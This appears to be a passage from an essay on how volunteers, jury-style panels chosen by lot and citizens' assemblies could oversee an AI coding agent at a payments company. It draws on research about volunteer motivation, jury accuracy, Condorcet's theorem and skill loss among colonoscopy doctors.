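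Studies of open-source software, whose code anyone may use and improve, offer a closer comparison. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combines 41 studies of people who contribute to it and to similar projects. Together, enjoyment, a sense of belonging and a wish to help correlated at 0.49 with contributors' stated intention to continue but only 0.21 with the work they did. For money, career and reputation, the correlations were 0.32 with intention and 0.28 with work. The contrast between the two groups of motives loses statistical significance when certain samples are excluded. Still, an organizer who asks applicants how committed they feel will probably overestimate how much checking they will do.

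Omidmand and Nosratabadi suggest that volunteers do less than they intend partly because they have to find time outside work, whereas employers set aside hours for paid contributors. If nobody needed a job, that obstacle would largely disappear, and volunteers might do more of what they intend unless other pastimes filled the time.

These correlations concern the amount of work people do, and an overseer can approve 400 changes a week without reading any of them. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, which pooled forty years of research, found that intrinsic motivation is the better predictor of the quality of people's work, while incentives better predict the quantity. This is encouraging for recruiting volunteer overseers, provided the people who sign up are interested in the work itself.

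### When payment puts people off

Even where nobody needs money, an organizer might want to pay overseers as a courtesy or to attract a few more applicants. But paying them could cause *motivation crowding out*, in which people become less willing to do something once it carries payment or penalties.

The debate goes back to *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which Richard Titmuss compared Britain's unpaid blood donors with America's mostly paid ones. He argued that paid blood would be of worse quality, because donors would conceal illnesses, and that it would cost more per unit. He also thought it morally better to leave people free to give. According to Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, he did not predict that payment would reduce the supply of blood, though many writers credit him with that prediction. He relied on national statistics and surveys, so he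 couldn't separate the effect of payment from other differences between the countries.

The best-known evidence that payment reduces willingness comes from a 1997 paper by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, who asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% among 305 residents when the question included compensation, and from 41.0% to 27.4% among 206 others in a second survey. The size of the offer made no difference. Many residents probably saw accepting the site as a civic duty until the offer turned it into a deal. They were only answering a survey question, though, and nobody was paid.

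In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson tested the idea with real decisions. They invited 262 Swedish students who had not recently given blood to take the health examination that new donors must pass. The students were randomly divided among three rooms. Those in the first were offered no payment, those in the second were offered 50 kronor (about $7), and those in the third could take the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

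| Offer | All students who agreed | Women who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 43% | 52% |
| 50 kronor | 33% | 30% |
| 50 kronor, to keep or give to charity | 44% | 53% |

The differences for the whole group could easily be due to chance. The drop among women was statistically significant, but Mellström and Johannesson had neither predicted a difference between the sexes nor designed the experiment to detect one. Niza and colleagues report that larger studies did not reproduce it.

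Studies of blood drives have mostly found the opposite. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012), in *Will There Be Blood?*, analyzed nearly 14,000 American Red Cross drives and ran a field experiment. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them more, without raising the share of donors who were ineligible. But a substantial part of the increase came from people who skipped a neighboring drive that offered no reward. Macis later described the three economists' review of field studies in four countries, in which 18 of 19 rewards, from T-shirts to a paid day off work, had a positive effect. The exception was a free cholesterol test, although people in earlier surveys had said they would like one.

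When Niza and colleagues pooled only randomized experiments, they found no clear effect of rewards on donation. The odds of donating were 1.22 times as high with a reward (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.63). This rules out a large average fall in donations but not a worthwhile increase.

*Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) accepts that outside incentives can strengthen or weaken intrinsic motivation. The theory predicts that a reward will weaken it when people feel controlled by the reward and strengthen it when they feel supported by it.

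The effect of a reward depends partly on its size. In *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024), 245 pairs of high-school students collected money for charity. Pairs who could keep 1% of what they raised, at the researchers' expense, collected less than pairs offered no incentive. Pairs who were promised public recognition and told how important the task was collected more than either group. In a US health study, *A Model for Rapid Innovation*, offering $50 for a blood sample brought in no more samples than the standard $25, but offering $100 raised the share of people who gave one from 0.35% to 1.31%.

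The effect of a reward also depends on what it seems to be for. Macis points out that blood drives usually gave rewards for turning up and did not call them payment, so donors could take them as thanks. Letting people give the money to charity may work for a similar reason, because they still look generous. But *Rewarding Altruism?*, by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, reports a separate field experiment in which people who received a surprise gift were less likely to donate afterwards than people who received none.

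Ending payment does not always leave people less willing to do the work than they were before they were paid. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* pooled experiments in which 2,894 farmers and other resource users made decisions about conservation. Payments increased conservation, and when the payments stopped, conservation did not fall below its level before they began.

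These findings may not hold in a society where nobody needs to earn. Payment makes a task more worthwhile, but it also makes other people less sure that the volunteer is being generous. If everyone were already comfortable, $7 or even $100 would do little to make the task more worthwhile, but it might raise just as much doubt about the volunteer's generosity. Payment could then put off more people than it attracts. No study has tested this, but the reasoning suggests that recognition, or money for a cause the overseer chooses, would be safer than a token fee.

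Rewards can also attract the wrong people. *Wellness testing in blood donation* reports that Brazilian donors who came for a free HIV test were less likely than regular volunteers to disclose risky behavior. Similarly, someone who became an overseer for a perk might hide a conflict of interest that would disqualify them.

### Volunteers who must meet a trained standard

Giving blood takes an hour and almost no skill. Volunteer organizations that require far more time and skill are a better guide to whether volunteers could staff AI oversight.

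| Volunteers | Training or entry requirement | Continuing commitment | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeboat crews in Britain and Ireland | About a year on probation, including a sea-survival course | Regular exercises, usually weekly, and being on call | More than 5,000 crew |
| Volunteer firefighters in the United States | Varies by state; a basic certificate usually takes more than 100 hours | Drills and call-outs | 897,750 in 1984; 676,900 in 2020 |
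| Lay magistrates in England and Wales | A few days of initial training, a mentor, then an appraisal | At least 13 days a year, ideally for five years or more | About 30,000 in the mid-2000s; 12,500 in 2022; 14,600 in 2024 |
| New-page reviewers on the English Wikipedia | 90 days' membership, 500 edits to articles and a record of sound judgment | No fixed hours | Several hundred |

The Royal National Lifeboat Institution, the charity that runs most of these lifeboats, says that only about one in ten of its volunteers joins with a professional background at sea. It therefore turns beginners into competent crew, as overseer bodies will also have to do once they run out of former engineers to recruit. Its 238 stations launch about 9,000 times a year in total, or roughly every ten days each, so crews get much of their practice from exercises. Many crew members stay for decades, and the charity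 gives a medal for twenty years' service. Overseers may have less reason to stay, because lifeboat crews are neighbors who pull people out of the water together, whereas nobody sees the harm an overseer prevents by stopping a double charge.

American fire departments have the same advantages but are still losing volunteers. According to the National Fire Protection Association, they had about a quarter fewer in 2020 than in 1984, while calls more than tripled. In the smallest communities, about a third of firefighters were over 50, which suggests that departments are better at keeping older members than at finding new ones.

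Lay magistrates have the job most like oversight. They hear evidence, decide whether it is good enough and can send people to prison, all without a law degree. Usually three sit together with a legal adviser who tells them what the law allows, which is why a few days of initial training can be enough. The payments company could use a similar panel to decide how many honest customers to inconvenience to stop one fraud. The panel would need a human adviser who can read the code in order to find the missing payment check.

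Rebuilding a volunteer body is also hard. The number of magistrates fell by more than half in about fifteen years. The government then ran a recruitment campaign and raised the retirement age from 70 to 75 in 2022, but two years later the total was still only about half its peak. Some of the recovery came from keeping magistrates who would otherwise have had to retire.

Patrolling Wikipedia is unpaid work that consists almost entirely of checking new articles and recent edits for vandalism, advertising and errors. On the German-language Wikipedia, established editors must approve a newcomer's changes before the public can see them. According to *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017), deleting newcomers' work helps preserve quality but makes them substantially less willing to contribute again.

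Her figures show that few people get through the first weeks. In a typical month, about 3,000 people made their first edit to an article on the German Wikipedia. About 500 of them edited at least twice over five days or more without being blocked, and about 370 of those passed a check for vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts. Without further encouragement, about 130 of those 370 (35%) made at least one edit the following month. If recruits to AI oversight dropped out at a similar rate, an organization that wanted fifty trained overseers would need more than a thousand candidates.

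### Recognition in place of pay

Two randomized experiments on Wikipedia also tested whether recognition keeps volunteers working. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) chose editors from the most productive 1% of contributors and gave some of them a "barnstar", an image that editors post on one another's pages as thanks. The recipients were 60% more productive than similar editors who had received nothing. They were also six times as likely to receive more barnstars from other people, so these later awards may explain part of the difference.

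Gallus tested awards on newcomers, whom Wikipedia was having more trouble keeping. She worked with respected editors to create a formal prize with its own page and a public list of winners. Each month for eleven months, she drew 150 winners at random from the new editors who had passed screening, and compared them with the rest. The experiment covered 4,007 people. In the month after the award, 42% of winners were active, compared with 35% of the others. Winners remained more likely to be active in each of the following four quarters. They were also more willing to do tedious but necessary work behind the scenes, such as coordination and maintenance.

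Gallus's study of a Wikipedia prize is some of the most useful evidence for a society where nobody needs to earn. The prize had no cash value, and it could not help anyone's career because Wikipedia editors mostly use pseudonyms. Its effect was modest. Most winners were still inactive a month later, and when only edits to articles are counted, 36% of winners were active, compared with 32% of non-winners. Gallus measured whether editors stayed but did not measure the quality of their work.

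The prize also depended on people knowing little about it, which an overseer body might not be able to ensure. The award page did not mention that Gallus had chosen the winners at random. Those who missed out could not be identified, and many may not have known that the award existed. In a team of six, everyone would know about the award and who had missed out.

Recognition seems to motivate people only when others can see it. In the open-source studies, Omidmand and Nosratabadi found that wanting a good reputation had a correlation of 0.35 with effort on platforms that display points, ranks or badges. They found no correlation on platforms without such displays, but only three samples came from those platforms. An overseer body could publish who found each fault. Publishing how many changes each person reviewed would be a mistake, because the quickest way to raise that number is to approve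 changes without reading them.

### Whether free time becomes civic effort

All of this assumes that people without jobs would spend some of their time on public work. In the United States, the research organization OpenResearch gave 1,000 adults on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that people who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours less a week than those who got $50. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and smaller amounts on activities such as travel and managing money, and volunteering was not among the main uses.

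The recipients were only slightly like people who don't need to earn. The money was too little to live on in most places and stopped after three years, so few could sensibly give up work. An extra 1.3 hours a week is not enough time to train as a lifeboat crew member or an overseer, and people might well use a free year differently from how they used those hours.

Retired people are a closer match, since many have a secure income and nearly all their time to themselves. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2015 survey found that 23.5% of people aged 65 and over had volunteered in the past year, compared with 28.9% of those aged 35 to 44. But older volunteers gave a median of 94 hours a year, while the median for volunteers of all ages was 52. Free time therefore seems to increase the hours each volunteer gives more than the share of people who volunteer.

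The same survey found that 27.2% of people with jobs volunteered, compared with 21.4% of those neither working nor looking for work. Part-time workers volunteered most, at 31.1%. Illness and caring for relatives keep some people out of both jobs and volunteering, so the comparison doesn't show that having a job makes people volunteer. But about two in five volunteers said they had started because someone asked them. Colleagues are among the people who ask, so a society without workplaces would need other ways of asking people to volunteer.

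Retirees also differ from people who have never needed a job. Most spent decades acquiring skills and the habit of turning up. In studies that follow people into retirement, those who volunteered beforehand are the most likely to volunteer afterwards. An organization could recruit retired engineers as overseers for perhaps twenty years, but there is no such evidence about people who never had a career.

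The most discouraging case is Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930 and left most families without work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published a study of the village in 1933. Although the villagers had more free time, they did less with it. Borrowing from the workers' library fell by about half, even though it had stopped charging for loans, and clubs and political organizations lost members. Many men could hardly say how they had spent their day.

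Marienthal is relevant because it is the only one of these cases in which almost a whole community stopped working. But its people were poor, had not chosen to stop, and had little hope of another job. They lived on relief payments far below their old wages and could lose them for taking casual work. People with a comfortable, permanent income would have more reason to plan ahead. Marienthal still suggests that clubs and civic groups can depend on the routine and contacts that work provides, and that free time alone will not replace these.

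None of the three groups is a good proxy for a society where nobody has to earn a living. Together, they suggest that an organizer should expect a minority of people to volunteer, some of them for many hours, and should establish the group's training and social life before relying on the group.

### How a volunteer body goes wrong

The most predictable problem is a shortage of people for dull tasks. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans uses a theoretical model to show that workers put unpaid time into tasks they enjoy, and that an employer who pays by the hour cannot get them to do less of those tasks than they want to. With volunteers, the same preference would leave the unattractive tasks undone. Blood plasma, which takes longer to give than whole blood, shows how large a shortage can become. An article from the economic research network CEPR reports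 that the European Union imports about 40% of the plasma it needs, and that the few countries that allow payment supply nearly 90% of the world's total. Volunteering has also declined over several decades in Australia and worldwide, according to the NSW Productivity and Equality Commission's *Supporting volunteer plasma donation* (2025).

At the payments company, average waiting times would hide this shortage. Volunteers might read every change to the fraud detector within an hour while routine database changes wait for three weeks. The organizer would have to record how long each kind of change waits and how often volunteers decline to review it.

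One remedy is to pay for the dull work, which need not drive away volunteers. *The Introduction of Paid Plasma in Canada and the U.S.* reports that unpaid blood donations did not fall when paid plasma centers opened in Canada and in some American cities. The organizer should still check where new recruits come from. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* warns that incentives may draw people away from other valuable work, as the Red Cross rewards drew donors from neighboring drives. Recruiting twenty overseers would not be worthwhile if half of them had left the fire department to join.

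Volunteers may also differ from the people the AI affects. Roughly four in five magistrates are 50 or over. Age makes little difference to spotting a missing payment check, but it may affect whose inconvenience a person takes seriously. An organizer could compare the ages, incomes and neighborhoods of volunteers with those of customers when people apply, when they finish training, and two years later. If the applicants are representative but those who stay are not, the problem is the training or the schedule, and more advertising will not fix it. If the applicants themselves are unrepresentative, calling people up by lot may be the only full remedy.

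Enthusiasts can take over a volunteer body without breaking any rule, because they attend every meeting. People who volunteer to oversee AI may well be those who most admire it or most distrust it. Admirers might approve changes too readily, and skeptics might block sound ones. The organizer could have two randomly chosen overseers independently review the same sample of changes, which would show whether some people almost always approve or block. The organizer should also track how many new members join on existing members' recommendations, and how long the same people have held the rule-making posts.

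Burnout is the hardest of these to notice early, because total output can stay high until the busiest people leave. Restivo and van de Rijt describe Wikipedia as depending on a core of extremely active contributors. Suppose the payments company had sixty volunteers checking 400 changes a week, and six of them did half the work. Each of the six would check about 33 changes a week, and each of the others fewer than four. If two of the six quit, membership would fall by 3% and the number of changes checked by 17%, unless the remaining four took on more work, which would make them likelier to leave too. The organizer could spot the risk earlier by tracking the share of checks done by the busiest tenth of members and how many weeks those members have gone without a break. The same figures would show that most of the other 54 check too little code to stay in practice, so they could not simply take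 over.

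## Calling people up by lot, as juries do

A volunteer body can run short of people for dull work, and the volunteers who stay may differ from the customers the AI affects. Drawing names at random deals with both problems, but it means relying on people who never asked to serve. Every day, American courts order randomly chosen residents to attend, and a group of them, usually twelve, decides whether a defendant goes to prison. Hardly anyone serves on a jury for the money, so the arrangement could survive in a society where nobody needs to earn a living.

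### What makes jurors try

A jury summons is a court order, so people come whether or not the case interests them. They hear one case and go home. They all hear the same evidence together, which makes it hard to skip the work. The judge explains the law and tells them which questions to answer. They then have to defend their views to one another, and their verdict takes effect.

No experiment has removed these features one at a time to see which matter. Some hints come from *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (Gastil, Deess and colleagues, 2008), a study of jurors in Washington State and seven other parts of the United States, which included interviews with twelve people who had just served. Eleven were satisfied with the deliberation, and all twelve would serve again. The less enthusiastic ones complained about a murder trial that had lasted three weeks, which suggests that short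 terms help. But all twelve had agreed to be interviewed, so they were probably happier than the average juror.

Gastil and colleagues also matched court records with voting records for 13,237 jurors in eight counties to see whether jury service affects voting. They compared jurors who deliberated with jurors whose trial ended before deliberation began, for example because the parties settled. Whether a trial ends early usually has little to do with the jurors, so the comparison resembles an experiment.

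Among people who had voted in fewer than half of earlier elections, serving on a criminal jury raised later turnout by about 4 percentage points if the jury reached a verdict and by about 7 if it deadlocked on at least one charge. The 4-point result is weak, since it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Jury service had no significant effect on people who already voted often, on civil jurors, or on alternates, who sit through a trial as reserves but don't deliberate. HuffPost reports that a later national study found higher turnout after certain civil cases.

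The result for alternates suggests that deliberating changes people more than watching does. Deadlocked juries also deliberated for nine hours on average, compared with three and a half for juries that agreed. Serving on an oversight panel might therefore make some people who would never have volunteered more active in public life. But voting takes far less time than a weekly shift checking code, and nobody has tested whether former jurors take on anything that demanding.

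### How many people answer a summons

Although jury service is a legal duty, fewer than half of the people summoned are qualified and available in American courts that qualify and summon people in a single step. *Performance Measures for Jury Operations* (Hannaford-Agor and Moffett, 2023), which surveyed court officials, found that this share fell from 52% in 2007 to 45% in the latest figures. The share who ignored the summons or failed to appear rose from 9% to 16%. The share qualified and available is 27% or less in a quarter of these courts and at least 50% in another quarter.

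Some people who seem to be refusing jury duty never received the summons. In Houston's district court, nonresponse reached 48% in 2022. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a research organization, attributes much of this to summonses that did not arrive (*Report recommends ways courts can increase juror response and participation*, 2024). RTI International, a research institute, adds that some people received theirs after the date they were supposed to appear. A second letter is the most efficient way to follow up, according to NCSC's *Best Practices for Jury Summons Enforcement* (2009).

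Courts also waste the time of people who do respond. Hannaford-Agor and Moffett found that courts told a third of available jurors not to come, and that nearly a quarter of those who came never reached a courtroom. An oversight panel that did this would soon lose whatever goodwill it had.

If nobody needed a job, fewer people would have a reason to be excused. The difference would probably be modest, because courts excuse only about 8% of the people they summon, including some who are ill or have no transport. Some of those who ignore the summons may be protecting their wages, but we can't tell from the survey how many.

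### How well juries decide

Nobody knows the correct verdict in most trials, so researchers compare juries with judges. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided criminal cases that a jury was hearing. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of 3,576 trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 trials in four places and found 75% agreement. Both studies counted a hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal. Juries were more lenient than judges. In the newer study, the jury acquitted when the judge would have convicted in 19% of all trials, and the reverse happened in 6%.

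These figures are less impressive than they look, because judges and juries both convict most defendants who go to trial. In the newer study, judges would have convicted 81% of defendants, and juries convicted 68%. If both had decided at random at those rates, they would still have agreed in 61% of cases. The actual agreement rate of 75% is clearly higher, but not by a huge margin. Agreement ranged from 64% in Washington, DC, to 89% in Maricopa County, Arizona, though the four courts may have tried different kinds of cases.

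Whether lay people can follow technical evidence matters more for AI oversight. If jurors got lost in complex cases, we would expect them to disagree with judges more often in those cases. Eisenberg and colleagues found little evidence of this. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* notes that Kalven and Zeisel found 79% agreement in personal injury cases, with no difference between easy and difficult ones. This is only partly reassuring, because judges usually have no scientific training either, so judge and jury may both misunderstand the same expert.

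Tests of individual jurors are less encouraging. Cheryl Thomas, a professor at University College London, showed 240 English jurors a simulated case in which the judge told them to answer two questions about self-defense. Solicitors Journal's *Young people the best at understanding judges* reports that 31% could identify both questions afterwards. Among jurors given a one-page written summary, 48% could. Of jurors under 30, 49% fully understood the spoken directions, compared with 21% of those over 50. A random draw would include more young people than the lay magistracy does, as most magistrates are over 50.

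Jurors do better as a group. Diamond, Murphy and Rose (2012), in *The “Kettleful of Law” in Real Jury Deliberations*, analyzed recordings of fifty real civil juries in Arizona, where every juror had a written copy of the instructions. About 79% of the jurors' comments on the law were accurate. Other jurors, or less often the judge, corrected 47% of the mistakes about the law.

More than half of the misunderstandings concerned something the instructions did not mention. Legal jargon caused fewer, but it could be expensive. One jury thought "services rendered" included lawyers' fees. When the jurors asked the judge, they were referred back to the same page of instructions, and they added a third to the damages. An overseer panel's briefing should therefore list what members must ignore as well as what they must decide, and somebody has to answer their questions properly.

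The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors* reviews experiments on how to help jurors remember and understand a case. Taking notes improves memory of the evidence, and explaining the legal issues before the evidence improves both memory and understanding. A written list of questions leading step by step to a verdict helps jurors apply the law. A full transcript is much less useful. In one experiment, jurors with a transcript remembered no more than jurors who had taken their own notes, and were worse at reaching the legally correct result. These aids don't turn lay people into experts. In another experiment, with 480 mock jurors, taking notes did not improve understanding of DNA evidence.

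### When a majority is better than its members

The mathematical case for panels comes from a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which applies to yes-or-no questions with a correct answer. If every member is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right more often than any one member, and adding members makes it more accurate.

If three members are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 0.7³, or 34.3%, of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With eleven members, it is right about 92% of the time.

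The theorem also implies that majority voting lowers accuracy when each member is right less than half the time. If each member is right 45% of the time, a majority of eleven is right only about 37% of the time. People might do worse than a coin toss if the evidence is misleading, for instance if a dangerous change to the payments software comes with a very plausible explanation.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose all eleven members read the same AI-written summary of an incident. The summary is sound in 80% of cases, and each member is then right 80% of the time. It is misleading in the other 20%, and each member is then right only 30% of the time. Each member is still right 70% of the time on average, but they now tend to be wrong about the same cases.

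| Members | Each right 70%, independently | Each right 45%, independently | Each right 70% on average, sharing one summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 43% | 76% |
| 11 | 92% | 37% | 81% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 16% | 80% |

When all the members read the same summary, the majority's accuracy can't rise much above 80%, because a bad summary misleads the majority on nearly every panel. Adding ninety members wouldn't help, and the money would be better spent on a second summary from a source that makes different mistakes.

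Discussion also makes members' errors less independent, since a confident speaker can persuade everyone of the same mistake. But in the Arizona recordings, discussion corrected many errors. A panel can get some of the benefits of both independent judgment and discussion if members privately write down a first vote and their reasons before they start talking.

### Why a larger panel may do less work

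Condorcet's theorem assumes that members are as well informed in a large group as in a small one. Economists who model committees drop this assumption because studying the evidence takes effort, and one member's vote changes the outcome only when the others are evenly split.

Suppose a member who reads the file is right 70% of the time, and one who doesn't is right half the time, by guessing. For someone deciding alone, reading raises the chance of a correct decision by 20 percentage points. On a panel, a member's vote changes the result only when the others split evenly. If the other two members of a panel of three have read the file, they split 42% of the time, so reading adds 8.4 points. On a panel of eleven, the other ten split evenly about 10% of the time, so reading adds about 2 points. A member who cares only about getting the right result may reasonably decide that 2 points are not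 worth an evening of reading.

If eight of the eleven reason this way and guess, the majority is right about 65% of the time, less often than one person who read the file. If the eight abstained, a majority of the three readers would be right 78% of the time. In these models, some people may still make an effort, because each person who stops reading can make the remaining readers' votes more important.

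Real jurors probably care about more than the result. They may feel a duty, or not want to look foolish in front of the others. They also can't easily avoid the evidence, because they have to sit in the room while witnesses present it. One mock-jury experiment in the Scottish review found that note-taking helped memory more in juries of twelve than in juries of six, perhaps because members filled gaps in one another's notes. If an oversight panel sends its members a 200-page file to read at home, they can more easily skip the evidence. It would be better to present it aloud and have each member explain their vote.

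### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly also chooses its members by lottery, but they discuss a public question and normally only make recommendations. Attendance is voluntary, which affects who comes.

In November 2025, EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held a citizens' assembly on AI in Lausanne with the University of Geneva. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177, or 2.5% of those invited, were willing to attend for four days. American courts get 45% from a compulsory summons. The organizers blame short deadlines and a technical subject for some of the low response.

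They then drew forty members by a lottery weighted to match the population. The weighting lowered the share of people with a university-level education from 49% of those willing to take part to 37.5% of the final group. It could not correct for everything that leads someone to give up two weekends to discuss AI. The final group voted regularly and was mostly financially comfortable.

Members heard a professor from the EPFL AI Center, two members of parliament and other speakers before writing their proposals. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and their views of AI became more favorable during the event. Learning about AI may have caused this change, but so may EPFL's influence, since it organized the event and supplied the main expert. The survey cannot separate the two explanations. A panel that oversees a company's AI should not get all its experts from that company, even if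 members find them fair.

The assembly produced twenty proposals, including one for an independent body to audit AI practices. EPFL presents them as a basis for further debate, and no authority had promised to adopt them or to explain why it rejected them.

AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave, with similarly little obligation to follow the answers. Landemore describes several attempts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She is a political theorist who helps design citizens' assemblies and advised OpenAI on one of these programs, so she is not neutral about their value. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas it gave less biased answers than the standard model. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published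 for Claude in January 2026, with help from outside experts and the model itself. OpenAI funded ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input, but Landemore says these efforts never came close to matching the company's reach.

In 2022, Meta held a forum that brought almost 6,500 people from 32 countries together in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two later forums covered generative AI. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes Meta's partnership with a Stanford research group, in which participants could learn about AI before giving their views. Landemore wants Meta to turn these one-off pilots into a permanent institution.

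Governments have also been slow. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. It recommended one again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI.

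The Swiss assembly shows that randomly chosen people can produce usable proposals on AI in four days. It provides no evidence about whether they would keep coming if nobody acted on their work. Giving a panel binding powers avoids that problem, but only for questions its members are able to decide.

### Which oversight tasks to give a panel

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes using assemblies to state what a society values and how much risk it accepts, and afterwards to review whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would still diagnose technical incidents, because that work needs speed and expert knowledge, and some of the information may be dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had already set. The proposal is based on reasoning about how assemblies work, not on a test of one, but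 the jury evidence broadly supports it.

A random panel is best suited to judging what an AI should aim for. At the payments company, somebody has to decide how many honest customers the fraud detector may inconvenience to stop one fraud. A lottery suits this decision because the people it picks resemble the customers whose cards will be refused. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply, because the question has no correct answer.

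Reviewing an incident is also similar to what juries already do. The events are over, the two sides can present evidence, and the panel can take several days. Specialists would first establish what the missing code did, and the panel might then decide whether the company ignored a warning before customers were charged twice.

A panel can also authorize serious steps, such as letting the agent release changes that no person has seen. For these decisions, a simple majority may be too easy to obtain. If eleven independent members each judge correctly 70% of the time, a simple majority would approve about 8% of harmful proposals. Requiring eight votes cuts that to about 0.4%, but it also cuts approval of sound proposals from 92% to 57%. That tradeoff is reasonable when the company can safely carry on as before and apply again with better evidence, but not when delay is itself dangerous.

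Selection by lot is poorly suited to continuous technical checking. In Gan and Gan's illustration, people without task-specific training catch about one error in eight and wrongly flag 5% of sound changes. If eleven such people voted independently on each change, a majority would catch roughly one error in a thousand. If the panel instead blocked any change that even one member flagged, it would catch about 77% of errors but also block 43% of sound changes, or 172 of the company's 400 every week. A random draw would occasionally include a retired payments engineer, but the company could not count on it, and a newcomer's term would be over by the time they had learned the code.

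### A panel for the payments company

A company cannot order strangers to attend, so a financial regulator would have to summon the panel under a law like the one for jury service. The panel could have eleven members and two alternates, drawn from adults in the places where the company operates. At the American courts' average yield, the regulator would have to send about thirty letters to get thirteen available people. If attendance were voluntary and people responded as they did in Switzerland, it would have to send more than 500.

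Each panel would consider one question, sit for up to five days and then disband. Its members could not be summoned again for several years. The regulator would pay their expenses and provide care for their children or other relatives, so that caring duties kept fewer people from serving.

On the first morning, members would learn how a payment works, what the agent does and which questions the panel must answer. They would keep a one-page list of those questions and a notebook arranged in the order of the evidence. Two engineers, one chosen by the company and one by the regulator, would then present the case aloud and take questions. If either engineer used an AI summary, the other would prepare an account from the original records without seeing the summary. Members would record a private vote with reasons, discuss the case, and vote again.

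The panel would have three powers. Once a year, it could set the maximum share of honest payments that the fraud detector may block. After a serious incident, it could publish findings and restrict the agent until the company had fixed the problem. It could also approve or refuse a major extension of the agent's powers, though approval would need eight votes. The company would have to comply with the panel's restrictions but could appeal to a court on points of law.

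The six engineers could still stop the agent without waiting for a panel. The panel would review any long shutdown within a week. It would also depend on the engineers to bring it the right cases, because eleven people chosen at random would not know that a duplicate-payment check had disappeared unless someone skilled enough to notice told them.

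## Keeping skills in practice after the job has gone

The six engineers at the payments company would notice a missing duplicate-payment check today because they spent years writing payment code. The agent writes that code now, so their successors may never learn to notice such a mistake. Whether the six still would in five years depends on how quickly the skill fades and how much practice it takes to keep it.

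### Two colonoscopy studies that disagree

The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from doctors who search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark anything suspicious in the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that used the software on some days but not others. On days without it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% in the three months before the centers introduced the software.

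Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They found no significant loss of skill.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with more than 2,000 past examinations | 6 with more than 1,000 past examinations and 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
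| When they worked without AI | On some days, while using it on others | For months, after losing it altogether |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma of any size, or a cancer | At least one polyp (growth) of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% (experienced), 31.9% (inexperienced) |
| Unaided detection afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% (experienced), 36.3% (inexperienced) |

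Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have kept the habit of waiting for it to mark something. In the last stage, the Norwegian doctors had to search for themselves in every examination, which gave anyone who had slipped a chance to recover. Pedersen and colleagues suggest for this reason that the loss may be temporary. Three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like, so a change of habit is the more likely explanation.

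The Norwegian measure would also miss some of the skill the Polish doctors lost. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) they found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before AI was introduced to 0.063 afterwards. They may mostly have overlooked small growths, many of which the Norwegian researchers did not count.

The Norwegian doctors may also have relied on AI less. The experienced ones found no more with it than without it, and people are unlikely to become dependent on a tool that doesn't change what they do. The seven inexperienced ones did find more with it (39.5%), but they were also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

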